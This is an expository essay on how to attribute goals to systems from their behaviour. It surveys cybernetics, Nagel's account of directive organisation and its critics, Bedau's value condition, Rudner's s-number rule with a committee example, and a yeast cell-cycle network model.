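# How to attribute a goal to a system from its behaviour

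## What it means to ask which state a system is aiming at

Many systems, living and artificial, tend to end up in the same condition whatever happens to them on the way, and people commonly describe such systems as having goals. To attribute a goal is to say which condition the system is aiming at. Suppose an observer finds that a room is at 20 degrees Celsius every morning of a winter. A thermostat set to 20 may be holding it there, or nothing may be, since a room deep inside a large building can stay at 20 because the rooms around it do. Even if the room has a control device, the same readings are consistent with different goals. The device could be set to exactly 20, or anything between 19 and 21. It might instead respond to dampness, and 20 degrees might be the temperature at which this room is dry enough.

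So the observer has to find out both whether the room, together with whatever heats it, is goal-directed at all and which of the states it could have settled in is the goal. These questions are easy to confuse. Andrew (1961), in *Criteria for Systems Models and Their Application to a Sociological Theory*, a doctoral thesis on the logic of explanation in sociology, separates them. Her procedure is to establish first that a system is teleological (from the Greek *telos*, an end or goal), then to determine its goal state, and only then to ask under what conditions the system reaches it.

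The two questions depend on each other. The philosopher Tugby's 2024 survey, *Teleology*, describes the obvious test: put the system in different situations and see whether its behaviour changes so that it still reaches some hypothesised goal. An observer therefore needs a candidate goal before starting the test. But other candidates may pass the same test. Suppose the observer opens the windows on several cold nights, shuts them again, and finds the room back at 20°C each morning. Each morning, the water in a glass on the sill is also liquid, and the metal of the radiator has expanded by a certain amount. All three states pass the test, so the observer can be quite sure that something is regulating the room and still not know which state it is aiming at.

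### The terms

Andrew defines a system as a set of variables that an investigator selects and that supposedly interact. Whether they do has to be tested. A *state variable* is a feature of the system that can take different values, which need not be numbers. For the room, the state variables might be the air temperature, the wall temperature and whether the heater is on. The system's *state* is the values of all its state variables at one time, for instance (17 degrees, 15 degrees, on). The outdoor temperature affects the room but is outside the chosen set, so Andrew calls it a *parameter*.

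Where the investigator draws the system's boundary affects the answer to the second question. Andrew's example is a car manufacturer. Its engineers aim to design the most durable and powerful car they can, its sales staff to sell as many cars as possible, and its accountants to maximise the gap between cost and price. The firm as a whole aims at long-run profit, and pursuing it sometimes keeps each department from reaching its own goal. Someone who studied only the engineers would name a different goal from someone who studied the firm, and both could be right about the system they had chosen.

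An *initial state* is the state in which an observed run of the system begins. An *end state* is one in which the system comes to rest or stays, whether or not anyone would call it a goal; a clock that has run down is in an end state. A *preferred end state* is one that the system tends towards more than towards its other possible end states. The word "preferred" is traditional and implies no feeling or wish. The *goal state*, or G, is the end state that the system is aiming at. Andrew treats any preferred end state as a goal state, which not everyone accepts.

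The goal G may be a set of states instead of a single one. *Goal-directedness*, an encyclopedia entry by Francis Heylighen and Cliff Joslyn on Principia Cybernetica Web, gives the example of human body temperature, which can be anywhere from about 35 to 40 degrees and still be compatible with survival. G may also be a relation to something that moves. A heat-seeking missile's goal is to close its distance to an aircraft, so it has to change course constantly to suppress deviations from that goal.

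Two further terms describe the behaviour that leads people to speak of goals. *Plasticity* is reaching the same state from different starting points, by different routes or under different conditions. *Persistence* is returning to a state, or to a course towards it, after a disturbance. *Operationalizing Goal Directedness* (Lee and McShea, 2020) illustrates both with a homing torpedo. The torpedo finds its way to the target ship whether it is launched from the south or the west (plasticity). If the noise of passing whales draws it off course, it turns back towards the ship once they have gone (persistence). The space a system moves through can also be abstract. Lee and McShea remark that a thermostat steers a house through a space whose only dimension is temperature.

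Persistence and plasticity overlap. A disturbance puts the system in a new state, and returning from there is much like starting from a different initial state. Lee and McShea accept this, and allow that persistence can be understood simply as a tendency to move towards the goal from any point. The two properties differ in how an observer collects the evidence, which means comparing many runs with different starting states for plasticity and disturbing the system in the middle of a run for persistence.

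Plasticity has several components, and Andrew thinks the variety of routes to a goal matters least. A system often finds its means by trial and error, and a means that worked once may fail when conditions change, so a list of the means it has used is little help in predicting what it will do next. The range of initial states and conditions from which it still reaches the goal is more informative.

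### Reaching a goal state and keeping one

Andrew also distinguishes persistence *toward* a goal state from persistence *in* one. Her example of the first is a hypothetical public agency that is failing to enforce health codes, which is its job, because staff keep leaving and their replacements do the work unevenly. The managers raise wages, define the jobs better and hold weekly meetings. Turnover drops and enforcement becomes adequate, so the agency has moved to a state it was not in before.

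For the second, she uses a case from the sociologist Peter Blau's study of two government agencies. When a member of one office fell ill, colleagues collected money for a present. In Andrew's reconstruction, the collections were haphazard and some people got nothing, which threatened the group's cohesion, so the office set up a "Sunshine Club" to organise the gifts. The group was already in the goal state, and the club kept it there.

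The two cases give an observer different evidence. A room that stays at 20 degrees with nothing acting on it gives no evidence of a goal, since a stone also stays where it is. The observer has to wait for a disturbance or cause one. A room that is warming up shows a direction, but may not show where the warming will stop. A heater that starts at 12 degrees can behave the same way up to 18 whether its thermostat is set to 18 or 20, so an observer who leaves when the room reaches 18 cannot tell which setting it has.

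### Purpose without a mind

The modern discussion grew out of an attempt by the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow, during the Second World War, to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell could reach it. In *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Pickering traces a short essay by Wiener, Bigelow and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth to that work. The essay became central to the founding of cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and organisms.

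In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow proposed studying an object through its inputs and outputs alone, leaving aside its internal structure. They called behaviour active if the object supplies the energy for its own reaction, which a thrown stone does not. They called active behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted" as directed to a final condition in which the object stands in a definite relation, in space or time, to some other object or event. A target-seeking torpedo meets this test, but a clock does not, because its movement tends towards no final condition, even though somebody made it for a purpose.

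They reserved the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour that works by negative feedback. In negative feedback, the gap between the object's present state and the goal controls what the object does next, so that signals from the goal hold back movements that would overshoot it. A snake striking at a frog acts purposefully but without such feedback, because the strike is over before anything the snake sees could correct it. When a patient with disease of the cerebellum lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. They suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control feedback in purposeful movement, because these swings closely resemble those of a machine whose feedback has too little damping.

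They admitted that "may be interpreted" is vague, but kept the concept of purpose because they found it useful. Later writers disagree about what sort of criterion the essay offers. Tugby places it in a behaviourist tradition, while Lee and McShea read it as an early attempt to define goal-directedness by internal mechanism. The essay supports both readings, since it sets internal structure aside but then uses control by an error signal as the criterion for teleology, and an outsider cannot always see that control.

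Rosenblueth and colleagues' definition of error does little to identify *which* state is the goal. They define the error as the difference between the object's present state and "the final state interpreted as the purpose", so one must already know the goal to compute it. This causes no trouble with a torpedo, because the people who built it know what it is for. The observer in the warm room has no such knowledge unless there is a dial to read.

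Part of the reason for keeping minds out of the account is an old suspicion that explaining behaviour by its purpose reverses cause and effect. Bees huddle together to keep warm, but the warmth comes after the huddling, so the explanation, read literally, makes a later event bring about an earlier one. Principia Cybernetica Web says that this seemed close to mysticism to scientists with a Newtonian outlook, and that teleology was associated with vitalism, the belief that a force outside matter animates living things. Rosenblueth and colleagues thought that the implication of backward causation alone had discredited teleology, and that scientists had discarded the useful notion of purpose along with it.

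Human behaviour aimed at a future state is easy to explain, because a present intention can cause it. Andrew gives the example of someone who gives up all social life to finish a thesis. The finished thesis does not exist yet, but the intention to finish it does, and that intention causes the behaviour. Torpedoes and thermostats have no intentions, and it is unclear what it would mean for a whole society to have one. Andrew instead explains what these systems do next by their present state and the laws that govern them. Tugby adds that a teleological explanation does not require the future event to happen, since a knife has the function of cutting even if it never cuts anything.

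Tugby points out that a purely behavioural test also has a practical advantage, since it would let an observer identify a system's goal without first knowing what each of its parts is for. In *A Cybernetic Analysis of Goal-Directedness*, Simon (1976) reports that most of those who had worked on the problem had tried to show that science could replace teleological terms with non-teleological ones. He lists R. B. Braithwaite, Ernest Nagel and Gerd Sommerhoff among those who attempted this for goal-direction, and Charles Taylor and Larry Wright as notable exceptions.

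### Functions in social science

The same problem came up in the 1950s in a dispute over how anthropologists and sociologists explain customs. They often explained a custom by naming its function. Andrew reports an example that the philosopher Richard Rudner took from the anthropologist Bronisław Malinowski. In this example, ritual wailing expresses a group's loss, expressing the loss goes with cohesion and solidarity, and cohesion is necessary to the group's survival, or at least correlated with it.

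Some statements of this kind can be reworded so that they no longer look teleological. "The function of anxiety is to prevent the recall of disturbing memories" becomes "unless a person has anxiety, that person recalls certain disturbing memories", and Andrew holds that the two have the same factual content. But the rewording drops any reason for picking out that consequence. Wailing, for example, has many effects, including hoarseness, but nobody calls hoarseness its function. Nagel stated the missing assumption in a formula that Tugby quotes: ascribing a function to an item in a system presupposes that the system is directed to some goal G, and that the item's function contributes to reaching or maintaining G.

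An anthropologist who explains wailing by the survival of the group assumes that the group is goal-directed and that survival is its goal state. Watching people wail establishes neither assumption. Cohesion is also an end state in Rudner's chain, and nothing in the chain shows why the explanation should continue to survival and stop there. Andrew treats cohesion as a step towards the goal in the wailing example but as the goal itself in the Sunshine Club example, where she grants that the agency would have gone on existing without the club.

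Sociologists faced this problem even when they avoided the word "goal". Alvin Gouldner, whose theory of organisations Andrew examines, denied that social systems have goals, yet he described them as straining to stop their parts from breaking away. Andrew replies that anyone who describes a system this way is treating it as goal-directed. The philosopher Carl Hempel, whom she quotes, stated the underlying assumption as a law of self-regulation: within certain limits, a system of the relevant kind will develop whatever traits it needs to continue operating. Whether a given society does this is an empirical question, which can be tested only after specifying what counts as continuing to operate.

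### A thermostat, a marble and a cat

Three simple systems illustrate much of the later disagreement. The usual example of a goal-directed machine is a thermostat with a heater, in a room that loses heat to the winter air. Whether the room starts at 12 degrees or 25, it ends near the setting, and it returns there after someone opens a window and shuts it again. The heater uses fuel to bring this about.

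A marble in a bowl has two state variables, position and velocity. If released anywhere on the inner slope, it rolls back and forth and settles at the bottom, and if someone flicks it, it settles there again. It shows both plasticity and persistence as defined above, yet few writers want to say that it aims at the bottom of the bowl. According to Principia Cybernetica Web, a stable system returns to equilibrium without doing any work, whereas a goal-directed system must intervene to hold a state that would not otherwise be an equilibrium. Nagel instead based the distinction on how the parts of a system respond to one another.

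A cat has been crouching at a mousehole for an hour. If someone carries it to the kitchen, it comes back. As far as anyone can observe, the state it reaches and keeps is sitting beside a hole in the wall. Most people would still say it is after a mouse, even if the mouse had died behind the skirting board a week earlier and no signal from it could reach the cat.

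## Nagel's account of directive organisation

Nagel, a philosopher of science at Columbia University, wanted to describe goal-directed systems without using the words "goal" or "purpose". He proposed that such a system has parts that compensate for one another's changes. Ordinary measurements could show whether a boiler or a kidney has such parts. He worked the idea out for sociology in "A Formalization of Functionalism" (1956) and gave it its best-known form in *The Structure of Science* (1961).

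### The formal conditions

Nagel considers a system S in surroundings that are assumed, for now, not to change. G is some state or property that S has or could have. S has parts A, B and C (or any number of parts), and whether S has G depends on the condition of each part. Nagel writes Ax for the state variable that describes part A, where x is its value, and likewise By and Cz. The state of S at any time is the combination (Ax, By, Cz), and S has G in some combinations but not others.

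S is *directively organised* with respect to G, over some period, if:

1. S has G at the start of the period.
2. A change in any one of the variables would take S out of G if the others kept their values. Nagel calls such a change a *primary variation*.
3. When a primary variation occurs, within certain limits, other variables change in such a way that S still has G a little later, or is on its way back to it.

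The changes in the third condition are the compensation. Compensation requires more than one combination of values to have G, because the system has to end up in a different combination from the one it started in. Andrew makes the same point when she writes that the new set of values has an "equivalence property" to the values at any other time the system is in its goal state. Unlike Nagel, she states the connection as the probability that a change in one variable will bring the right adjustment in the others, so her version allows for a system that sometimes fails to adjust.

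The definition includes the phrase "within certain limits". Every real system can compensate for some changes and not for others, so Nagel specifies the range of primary variations that S can handle. A system with a wider range is more directively organised, and later writers have tried to quantify this. Nagel represents the surroundings with one more variable and treats a change in it as another possible primary variation.

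Nagel's conditions do not specify how a change in A brings about the change in B, so they would cover any mechanism that produced the right pattern of changes. Rosenblueth and colleagues, by contrast, had made negative feedback part of what "teleological" means.

### Body temperature

Let S be a human body and G a core temperature between 36 and 38 degrees. Three variables matter most: the heat the muscles and organs produce, the heat that leaves through the skin (which depends on how much blood flows near the surface), and the heat evaporating sweat carries away. A person at rest might be in roughly the state (100, 80, 20), in watts. The temperature holds steady because the body loses as much heat (80 + 20) as it produces (100).

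The person then walks up a steep hill, and heat production rises to 400 watts. If the other two variables kept their values, the body would be in the state (400, 80, 20), with 300 watts more coming in than going out. That surplus would warm a 70-kilogram body by one degree about every fourteen minutes, so the walker would soon leave G. The rise in heat production is therefore a primary variation. In a healthy walker, the blood vessels in the skin widen, the sweat glands start working, and the body moves to something like (400, 150, 250). Heat loss again matches heat production, and the core temperature stays within the range.

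On a hot and humid day, sweat drips off instead of evaporating, so the third variable cannot rise far enough, and a climb that was harmless in spring takes the walker out of G. A fall into cold water is a change in the surroundings. Heat loss through the skin rises sharply, the vessels narrow to reduce it, and shivering raises heat production, but these responses also compensate only up to a point.

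### Independent variables and directive correlation

Nagel also requires the variables to be independent. Within certain limits, any value of one variable at a given moment must be compatible with any values of the others at that moment. The walker's body meets this requirement. Muscles can produce 400 watts while the skin stays dry, as happens in people born without working sweat glands. Muscle output and sweating rise together only because of a particular arrangement of nerves and glands.

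In 1961 Nagel justified the requirement as a way to avoid redundant descriptions, as Bedau notes in *Goal-directed systems and the good*. If someone listed a room's temperature in Celsius and in Fahrenheit as two variables, every change in one would come with a change in the other. This would look like coordination between parts, although there is only one quantity. The requirement later became Nagel's main defence against the charge that his account covers far too much.

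Nagel took it from Gerd Sommerhoff, whose *Analytical Biology* (1950) contains a closely related analysis. Morton Beckner's 1967 encyclopedia entry *Teleology* explains Sommerhoff's central concept, *directive correlation*, with the example of a mechanism that keeps pointing at a moving target. The two variables are the target's position and the direction in which the mechanism points, and the goal state is that the mechanism points at the target. The variables are directively correlated with respect to that state if they meet three requirements. First, they must be independent, so that the mechanism could in principle point in any direction wherever the target is. Second, an earlier value of some steering variable, which Sommerhoff calls "coenetic", must at least partly cause both. Third, this causation must give them values that are together sufficient for the goal state. In the example,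 the steering variable is the target's position a moment earlier. Sommerhoff reserves the term "purposive behaviour" for cases like this, in which the steering variable is one of the two correlated variables.

Beckner uses a river to show why independence matters. A river persistently reaches the sea and goes round every obstacle, yet nobody calls the sea its goal. Sommerhoff's analysis excludes the river because its direction of flow is not independent of the terrain.

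Sommerhoff describes two variables that a common cause coordinates, and Nagel describes parts that cancel one another's effects on G. Both locate goal-directedness in the way processes fit together when they could have varied independently. Beckner finds the same strategy in Braithwaite, who is better known for *variancy*, the range of surrounding conditions under which a system attains its goal.

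### The 1977 lectures

Nagel returned to the subject in two lectures at Columbia in March 1977, published as "Teleology Revisited". In them he answered a rival account from the biologist Ernst Mayr, who held that a process is goal-directed if an evolved program, above all a genetic one, guides it to an endpoint. Nagel replied that the knee-jerk reflex is programmed in this sense but is not goal-directed. According to Suppes (2012), in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures Teleology Revisited*, the reason is that the reflex lacks persistence.

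Nagel's main objection to Mayr was that people cannot see the program, so they must use something else to judge whether a process is goal-directed and what its goal is. Nagel concluded that the definition should be behavioural. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, finds this unconvincing because it confuses what makes a process goal-directed with how people find out that it is. The criticism seems right, but someone who knows only a system's behaviour must still use that behaviour to attribute a goal to it, whatever the correct definition is.

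The lectures restate the account, now called the system-property view, in terms of plasticity, persistence and the independence of variables. Nagel's main example is the water content of the blood, which a healthy body keeps at about 90 per cent. After a large drink the kidneys take more water out of the blood, and after heavy sweating the muscles release more water into it. Bedau describes such systems in terms of *deflecting* forces, which move the system away from G, and *restoring* forces, which bring it back. The system is persistent if, within limits, the restoring forces come to balance the deflecting ones.

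Independence also became relative to the state of knowledge, because two variables count as independent if no known law of nature connects them. A discovery in physics could therefore change which systems count as goal-directed. Suppes reports that Nagel accepted this as an honest admission of a common situation in science. Nagel had already pointed out in 1961 that people once regarded the fall of heavy bodies and the rise of smoke as goal-directed, because they believed that each kind of thing moved towards its natural place.

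### The equilibrium objection

The most common objection to Nagel's account is that many systems which plainly have no goals satisfy it. The standard example is the marble in the bowl, which is both plastic and persistent. Another is a pendulum in a draughty room, which ends up hanging straight down however the gusts have pushed it. Almost anything that settles into an equilibrium also satisfies the account, including frictionless pendulums, whose equilibrium is a regular swing. Nagel conceded that persistence and plasticity apply to "well nigh all processes in which some equilibrium state is restored".

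Nagel declined to accept the result and call the marble goal-directed, because a concept that applies to nearly everything distinguishes nothing. Bedau adds that accepting the result would make a defective system count as directed to the wrong goal. If a thermostat's dial has slipped and the room now settles at 26 degrees instead of 20, the system is plastic and persistent with respect to 26. Bedau thinks it would be a mistake to call 26 the thermostat's goal. But any observer who had to go by behaviour would give that answer, and it is not obviously wrong.

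Bedau also rejects the proposal that a system with these properties has a goal only if someone takes an interest in the state it returns to. Undiscovered organisms pursue goals in which no human takes an interest, and a person who cares whether a marble returns to the bottom of its bowl does not give the marble a goal by caring.

Nagel's own answer was the independence requirement. When a pendulum hangs at an angle θ from the vertical, the force pulling it back is mg sin θ, where m is the mass of the bob and g the strength of gravity. For a given pendulum the angle fixes the force, so the deflection and the apparent response to it are one variable described in two ways. But in a heated room the window and the heater are separate variables, because the window can be open while the heater is off.

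### Attempts to repair the account

Okasha calls the independence requirement "somewhat obscure", and what it excludes depends largely on which variables have to be independent. Bedau goes through the possibilities and points out that if the requirement is only that at least two independent variables govern the system, it excludes the ideal pendulum but almost no real one. A pendulum still has no goal when its bob hangs from a rubber band whose length varies with the temperature, although gravity and temperature are then two independent variables. Nor does it have a goal when it hangs from a balloon, where the strength of gravity varies with the balloon's height, which depends on the air pressure.

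Another of Bedau's examples, a bowl with a marble in it that floats on a pond, satisfies even Nagel's original conditions. Here G is the marble's resting at the lowest point of the bowl. The bowl's tilt and the marble's position are independent, because at a given moment the marble could be anywhere in the bowl whatever the tilt. Suppose a wave tilts the bowl. If the marble stayed where it was, it would no longer be at the lowest point, so the tilt is a primary variation. The marble rolls to the new lowest point, which restores G while the bowl is still tilted, and so compensates for the tilt in the same sense that the walker's sweating is compensation.

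Perhaps the temperature of the rubber band is irrelevant, since it does nothing to bring the bob back. One could require at least two independent *restoring* forces. The blood-water system has two, the kidneys and the muscles. But so does a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet underneath, since both gravity and magnetism pull the bob back to the middle. Requiring the restoring forces to be coordinated with each other would exclude this pendulum, but it would also exclude the blood-water system. The kidneys and the muscles both respond to the concentration of water in the blood, but neither responds directly to the other, so they are no better coordinated than gravity and magnetism.

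Nagel's remark about the pendulum suggests instead that the restoring force must be independent of the deflecting force. Andrew Woodfield criticised this version in *Teleology* (1976). It excludes too much, because a system that is working properly regulates itself by matching the restoring force to the deflecting force. The walker's sweating, for example, depends on the heat from the walker's muscles.

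So in 1977 Nagel refined the requirement. The two variables must be independent except for the connection that the system itself creates. His example is the Watt governor, a pair of weighted arms that a steam engine spins. As the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards, and a linkage from the arms reduces the steam supply. When the governor is disconnected, any engine speed is compatible with any spread of the arms, because no law of nature connects them. They vary together only when the governor is attached. The way the machine is built creates this connection, whereas the laws of physics determine how the force on a pendulum depends on its angle.

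Bedau replies that the marble also passes this test. If someone shatters the bowl or slices off its sides, nothing brings the marble back, which shows that the balance of forces depended on how the system was built. The comparison is not quite fair to Nagel, because smashing the bowl removes the slope that supplies the restoring force, whereas unhitching the governor leaves both variables in place and free to take any values. A door with a spring that pulls it shut is a better example. With the spring unhooked, the door can stand at any angle, whatever the spring's length. Once the spring is hooked up again, the door returns to the same position whenever someone opens it. The door passes Nagel's revised test as well as the governor does, but few people would say that it is aiming to be closed.

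### Energy and feedback

The remaining repairs concern the system's internal workings. The philosopher Robert Van Gulick suggested that the causal route from deflection to restoration must not be too simple and direct. Bedau responds by imagining a pendulum with a complicated causal route. A steel bob hangs on a rubber band above an electromagnet, in a chamber without gravity, and the whole pendulum is coupled to another one. A generator driven by a distant waterfall powers the magnet, and the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge sets the temperature of the rubber band. The added complexity does not make the pendulum goal-directed.

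Principia Cybernetica Web requires a goal-directed system to do work to hold its state. Bedau does not discuss this condition, but his machine is a counterexample to it as well. With no gravity in the chamber, nothing would return the bob to the middle if someone cut the current, so only the magnet's work keeps it there. The whirlpool above a bath's plughole also depends on a continual flow of water and forms again after a hand passes through it. Spending energy may be necessary for having a goal, but it is not sufficient.

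Feedback is a more promising requirement, but which systems meet it depends on how strictly one defines it. On a loose definition the marble has feedback, because its distance from the bottom produces a force that reduces that distance. A stricter definition would require part of the system to detect the deviation and use it to control a separate supply of energy, as the small current in a thermostat switches on a furnace. The marble, the door and the steadily powered electromagnet all fail this test.

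Bedau mentions feedback only in a note, where he says that accounts based on internal structure are open to similar conclusions. His method of adding parts to a pendulum and observing that it is still obviously not goal-directed is less persuasive here. If one adds a sensor that turns the magnet up when the bob drifts and down when it returns, the result is a device for controlling position, and it is hard to say why it is less goal-directed than a thermostat.

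A strict feedback requirement, however, also excludes some behaviour that people ordinarily regard as goal-directed, such as the snake's uncorrected strike at a frog. Okasha gives the example of a salmon heading for the stream where it hatched, which has since dried up. A definition based on feedback alone cannot explain what this salmon is aiming at, because there is no stream to send signals back. An observer who insists on feedback can therefore rule out the marble as goal-directed, but needs another account of the snake and the salmon. The observer must also look inside the system, or infer what is inside it, which Nagel had hoped to avoid.

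### Bedau's proposal that a goal must be good for something

Bedau thinks that all these repairs fail because they try to reduce a difference in kind to a difference in complexity. He argues that the marble lacks *value*, because its return to the bottom of the bowl does no good to anyone or anything. A woodpecker's search for grubs benefits the woodpecker, and a governor benefits the people who use the engine.

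To test the idea, Bedau leaves the marble and bowl unchanged but adds a beneficiary. In one example, they form an organ that keeps an animal balanced as long as the marble stays in the middle. In another, people place the marble and bowl on various surfaces to find out how steady the surfaces are. The marble obeys the same laws as before, but it now has a function, and Bedau says it has become part of a goal-directed system. He argues that the added complexity of the animal or the user doesn't explain the difference, because a marble and bowl could also be part of a complicated solar system with many moons and comets without having a goal.

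Bedau uses "good for" in a sense that applies to more than conscious creatures. Water is good for a plant because the plant has interests of its own, such as survival, whatever anyone else may want from it. A whirlpool needs water to last, but water is not good for it because it has no interests. Bedau proposes value as a necessary condition of having a goal, but does not claim that it is sufficient. In a note he relaxes the condition, allowing that it may be enough if a suitable person believed or intended that the system would be of value.

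If Bedau is right, disturbing a system and watching it recover can never establish that it has a goal, because the marble in the animal and the marble on the table behave identically.

The best answer is that his examples show how things acquire functions, which are different from goals. The marble in the animal has a function because it helps the animal balance, but the goal belongs to the animal, whose muscles correct its posture when it leans. Beckner holds that an activity is purposive because of how it is controlled and has a function because of what it contributes to, so in principle an activity could be purposive without having a function. His example is a male moth that homes in on the scent of a female after someone has put the scent on a surface covered with insecticide. The moth's flight is as well directed as ever, but it kills the moth.

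Bedau could reply that homing on the scent is usually good for moths. A weapon is a harder case for him. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, reports Rosenblueth and Wiener's 1950 point that a weapon could turn out to be directively organised to kill innocent victims, contrary to its designer's intentions. Where the deaths benefit nobody, Bedau's relaxed condition applies only if it is enough that the designer meant the weapon to be useful for something else. But then the value belongs to a goal that the weapon is not pursuing, so it cannot explain why pursuing these victims counts as goal-directed. Tugby also points out that, on the view Nagel shares, a system with the right organisation could be goal-directed even if it came about by accident.

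This answer removes the reason for making value a requirement, but it does not supply a condition that excludes the marble and the door. Strict feedback is the closest candidate, but it has the drawback already described.

Value would also be an unreliable guide to *which* state is the goal. Okasha discusses an example from the philosopher Larry Wright, in which freshwater plankton move up and down during the day, keeping the light around them roughly constant. Experiments with artificial lights can show that they respond to light. But they probably benefit from something that accompanies the light level, such as being harder for predators to catch. An observer who looked for what benefits the plankton would name safety from predators, even though the plankton adjust their depth to the light.

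### One system and several Gs

Even if some condition excluded every marble and pendulum, Nagel's analysis would leave open which state is the goal. It defines directive organisation as a relation between a system and a state G that the investigator has already chosen. Andrew, whose procedure also identifies the goal state first, writes that finding it "requires observation", but Nagel's definition does not specify what to look for.

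Many different states could serve as G for the walker on the hill. G was a core temperature between 36 and 38 degrees, but it could also be a temperature between 35 and 39. Without the widening vessels and the sweat, the extra 300 watts of heat would take the walker out of this wider range too, though it would take longer. G could also be the state in which the body loses heat as fast as it produces it. The start of the climb upsets that balance at once, and the same changes in the skin restore it. G could even be a certain density of the blood, so far as density depends on temperature. The limits differ slightly from one G to the next, because a disturbance large enough to remove a narrow G may be too small to remove a wide one. But each of these states meets the three conditions, with the same parts compensating for the same changes.

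Nagel required G to be distinctive of the system, not accidental to it. This requirement might exclude the density of the blood, if one could say what makes a state distinctive without already knowing the system's goal. It does not help one choose between a range of two degrees and a range of four. Okasha concludes that no version of the systems view has identified *the* goal of a process, and that a system's actual behaviour leaves its goal heavily underdetermined. For each of the walker's states, the body would pass Nagel's test.

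## Rudner's count of initial states

Richard Rudner proposed a way to choose between a system's candidate goals. For each end state, he counted the different initial states from which the system arrives there, and he took the end state with the highest count to be the goal. Because this rule compares candidates with one another, it can choose between several that pass Nagel's conditions, which test each candidate separately.

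Rudner edited the journal *Philosophy of Science* from 1959 to 1975, according to *neo positivist philosophy of social science* (2009), a critical essay on his work. He set out the rule in "The Problem of Functionalism", a manuscript for a 1959 research conference of the Michigan Department of Mental Health. The version below comes from Andrew's thesis. Rudner was on her committee, and she says she developed her discussion from his paper, so some of the details may be hers. Rudner later devoted the last chapter of *Philosophy of social science* (1966) to "Functionalism and other problems of teleological inquiry", but the version below does not come from that book.

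The *s-number* of an end state E, written s(E), is the number of initial states from which the system arrives at E. A system prefers one end state, E₁, to another, E₂, if s(E₁) is greater than s(E₂). Its preferred end state, and so its goal state, is the one with the greatest s-number. Rudner pointed out that this works only if every initial state is equally likely.

The rule requires only a list of the values each variable can take, not measurements. This made it attractive for sociology, where a variable might have the values "formal" and "informal". Andrew compares such cases to drawing a ball from an urn, where the chance of drawing a black one depends on the number of balls of each colour, not on their size or weight.

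### A committee with 27 states

Rudner illustrated the rule with systems of three elements, each of which could vary in three ranges. Here is an invented example of the same size. Three members of a committee each favour a low budget (0), a middle one (1) or a high one (2). In state 012, the first member favours the low budget, the second the middle and the third the high. At the meeting, everyone adopts the majority's choice, or the middle budget if all three disagree. The committee has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible initial states and three end states.

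| End state | Initial states that lead to it | s(E) |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 000, 001, 010, 100, 002, 020, 200 | 7 |
| 111 | 111, 110, 101, 011, 112, 121, 211, 012, 021, 102, 120, 201, 210 | 13 |
| 222 | 222, 220, 202, 022, 221, 212, 122 | 7 |

The committee prefers the middle budget under Rudner's rule, because 13 initial states lead to it and 7 lead to each of the others. The middle budget's entire lead comes from the six states in which no two members agree. The 13 include 111 itself, because a committee that starts in agreement stays in the same state.

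These numbers depend on how the committee makes decisions. Suppose the members always give in to whoever wants to spend the most. The variables and end states stay the same, but s(000) is 1, s(111) is 7 and s(222) is 19, so the preferred end state is the high budget. An observer who attended only meetings where two members favoured the higher of two figures would see the same outcomes under either procedure.

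This is why Andrew writes that finding the s-number requires a theory that gives the laws by which the variables interact. With 27 states, an observer could instead watch a meeting from each starting point. But most systems have far too many states for that, and many never occur while anyone is watching, so the observer needs a theory to work out where the system would have gone from them.

Rudner thought that the social sciences could have theories of this kind. He defined a theory as a systematically related set of testable statements that includes some lawlike generalisations. From such a theory, one could deduce the outcome of an initial state that nobody had observed. *Neo positivist philosophy of social science* objects that social scientists more often have a number of fairly independent models, each covering one mechanism. If so, the count is hardest for societies and organisations,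 the systems Rudner and Andrew most wanted to understand. Andrew concedes that social organisations are hard to observe repeatedly, and she recommends combining observation, historical data and reasoning about which end states are possible. That might produce a list of end states, but it would not show how many initial states lead to each.

### Varying the surroundings instead

Like the s-number, Braithwaite's variancy measures how many ways there are of reaching a goal, but one finds it by changing the surroundings and keeping the initial state fixed, rather than the reverse. For a heated room, one would find the s-number by starting at 12, 15, 25 degrees and so on in the same weather, and the variancy by starting at 12 degrees every time in different weather.

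In Andrew's summary of Braithwaite, a system has plasticity if its variancy has more than one member, that is, if it reaches the goal under more than one set of surrounding conditions. To predict that the system will reach its goal, we must show that its variancy contains every set of conditions likely to occur.

The committee illustrates the difference. Suppose an outside official decides which budget the members adopt when all three disagree. From the initial state 110, the committee reaches 111 whatever the official decides, so the variancy for 111 has three members. From 012, it reaches 111 only if the official picks the middle budget, so the variancy has only one member. The official's choice also affects the s-numbers. If the official picks the low budget, s(000) rises to 13 and s(111) falls to 7. An s-number therefore depends partly on the system's surroundings, and a change in them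 can change which end state has the greatest s-number.

An investigator can estimate a variancy without a theory, by looking at the conditions under which similar systems have reached the goal in the past. Andrew notes that to make a prediction this way, the investigator must infer the variancy from past cases and then infer that future conditions will fall inside it. She regards the s-number and the variancy as two aspects of plasticity, and thinks that Braithwaite would give more weight to the variancy. But the variancy is defined for a goal already identified, so it does not help an investigator find one.

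### Counting the states of a yeast cell

Biologists have done counts like Rudner's for other reasons. Li, Long and colleagues (2004), in *The Yeast Cell-Cycle Network Is Robustly Designed*, modelled the proteins that control how a budding yeast cell grows and divides. Their simplified network has 11 components, each a protein or a small group of proteins. Each component is either active or inactive, so the network has 2¹¹ = 2,048 possible states. At each step, a component becomes active if more of the active components activate it than inhibit it, and inactive if the reverse holds. If the numbers are equal, it stays as it was, except that some components switch off when nothing is acting on them.

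Li and colleagues ran the model from all 2,048 initial states. Every run ended in one of seven stationary states, which had s-numbers of 1,764, 151, 109, 9, 7, 7 and 1. (An s-number of 1 means the network is in that state only if it starts there.) The state with 1,764, or 86 per cent of the total, is the resting state of G1 (G for "gap"), the phase in which a cell waits for the signal to divide.

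So the rule picks out a state that biologists already regarded as special. But the count is less impressive than it looks. Li and colleagues also generated random networks with the same numbers of components and of activating and inhibiting links, and about 10 per cent had an end state reached from at least as many initial states. The yeast network's routes were much more unusual. Runs from across the 2,048 states tended to join the normal sequence of cell division and follow it to the resting state, and only 0.25 per cent of the random networks showed as much convergence. The s-number does not measure this convergence because it does not take routes into account.

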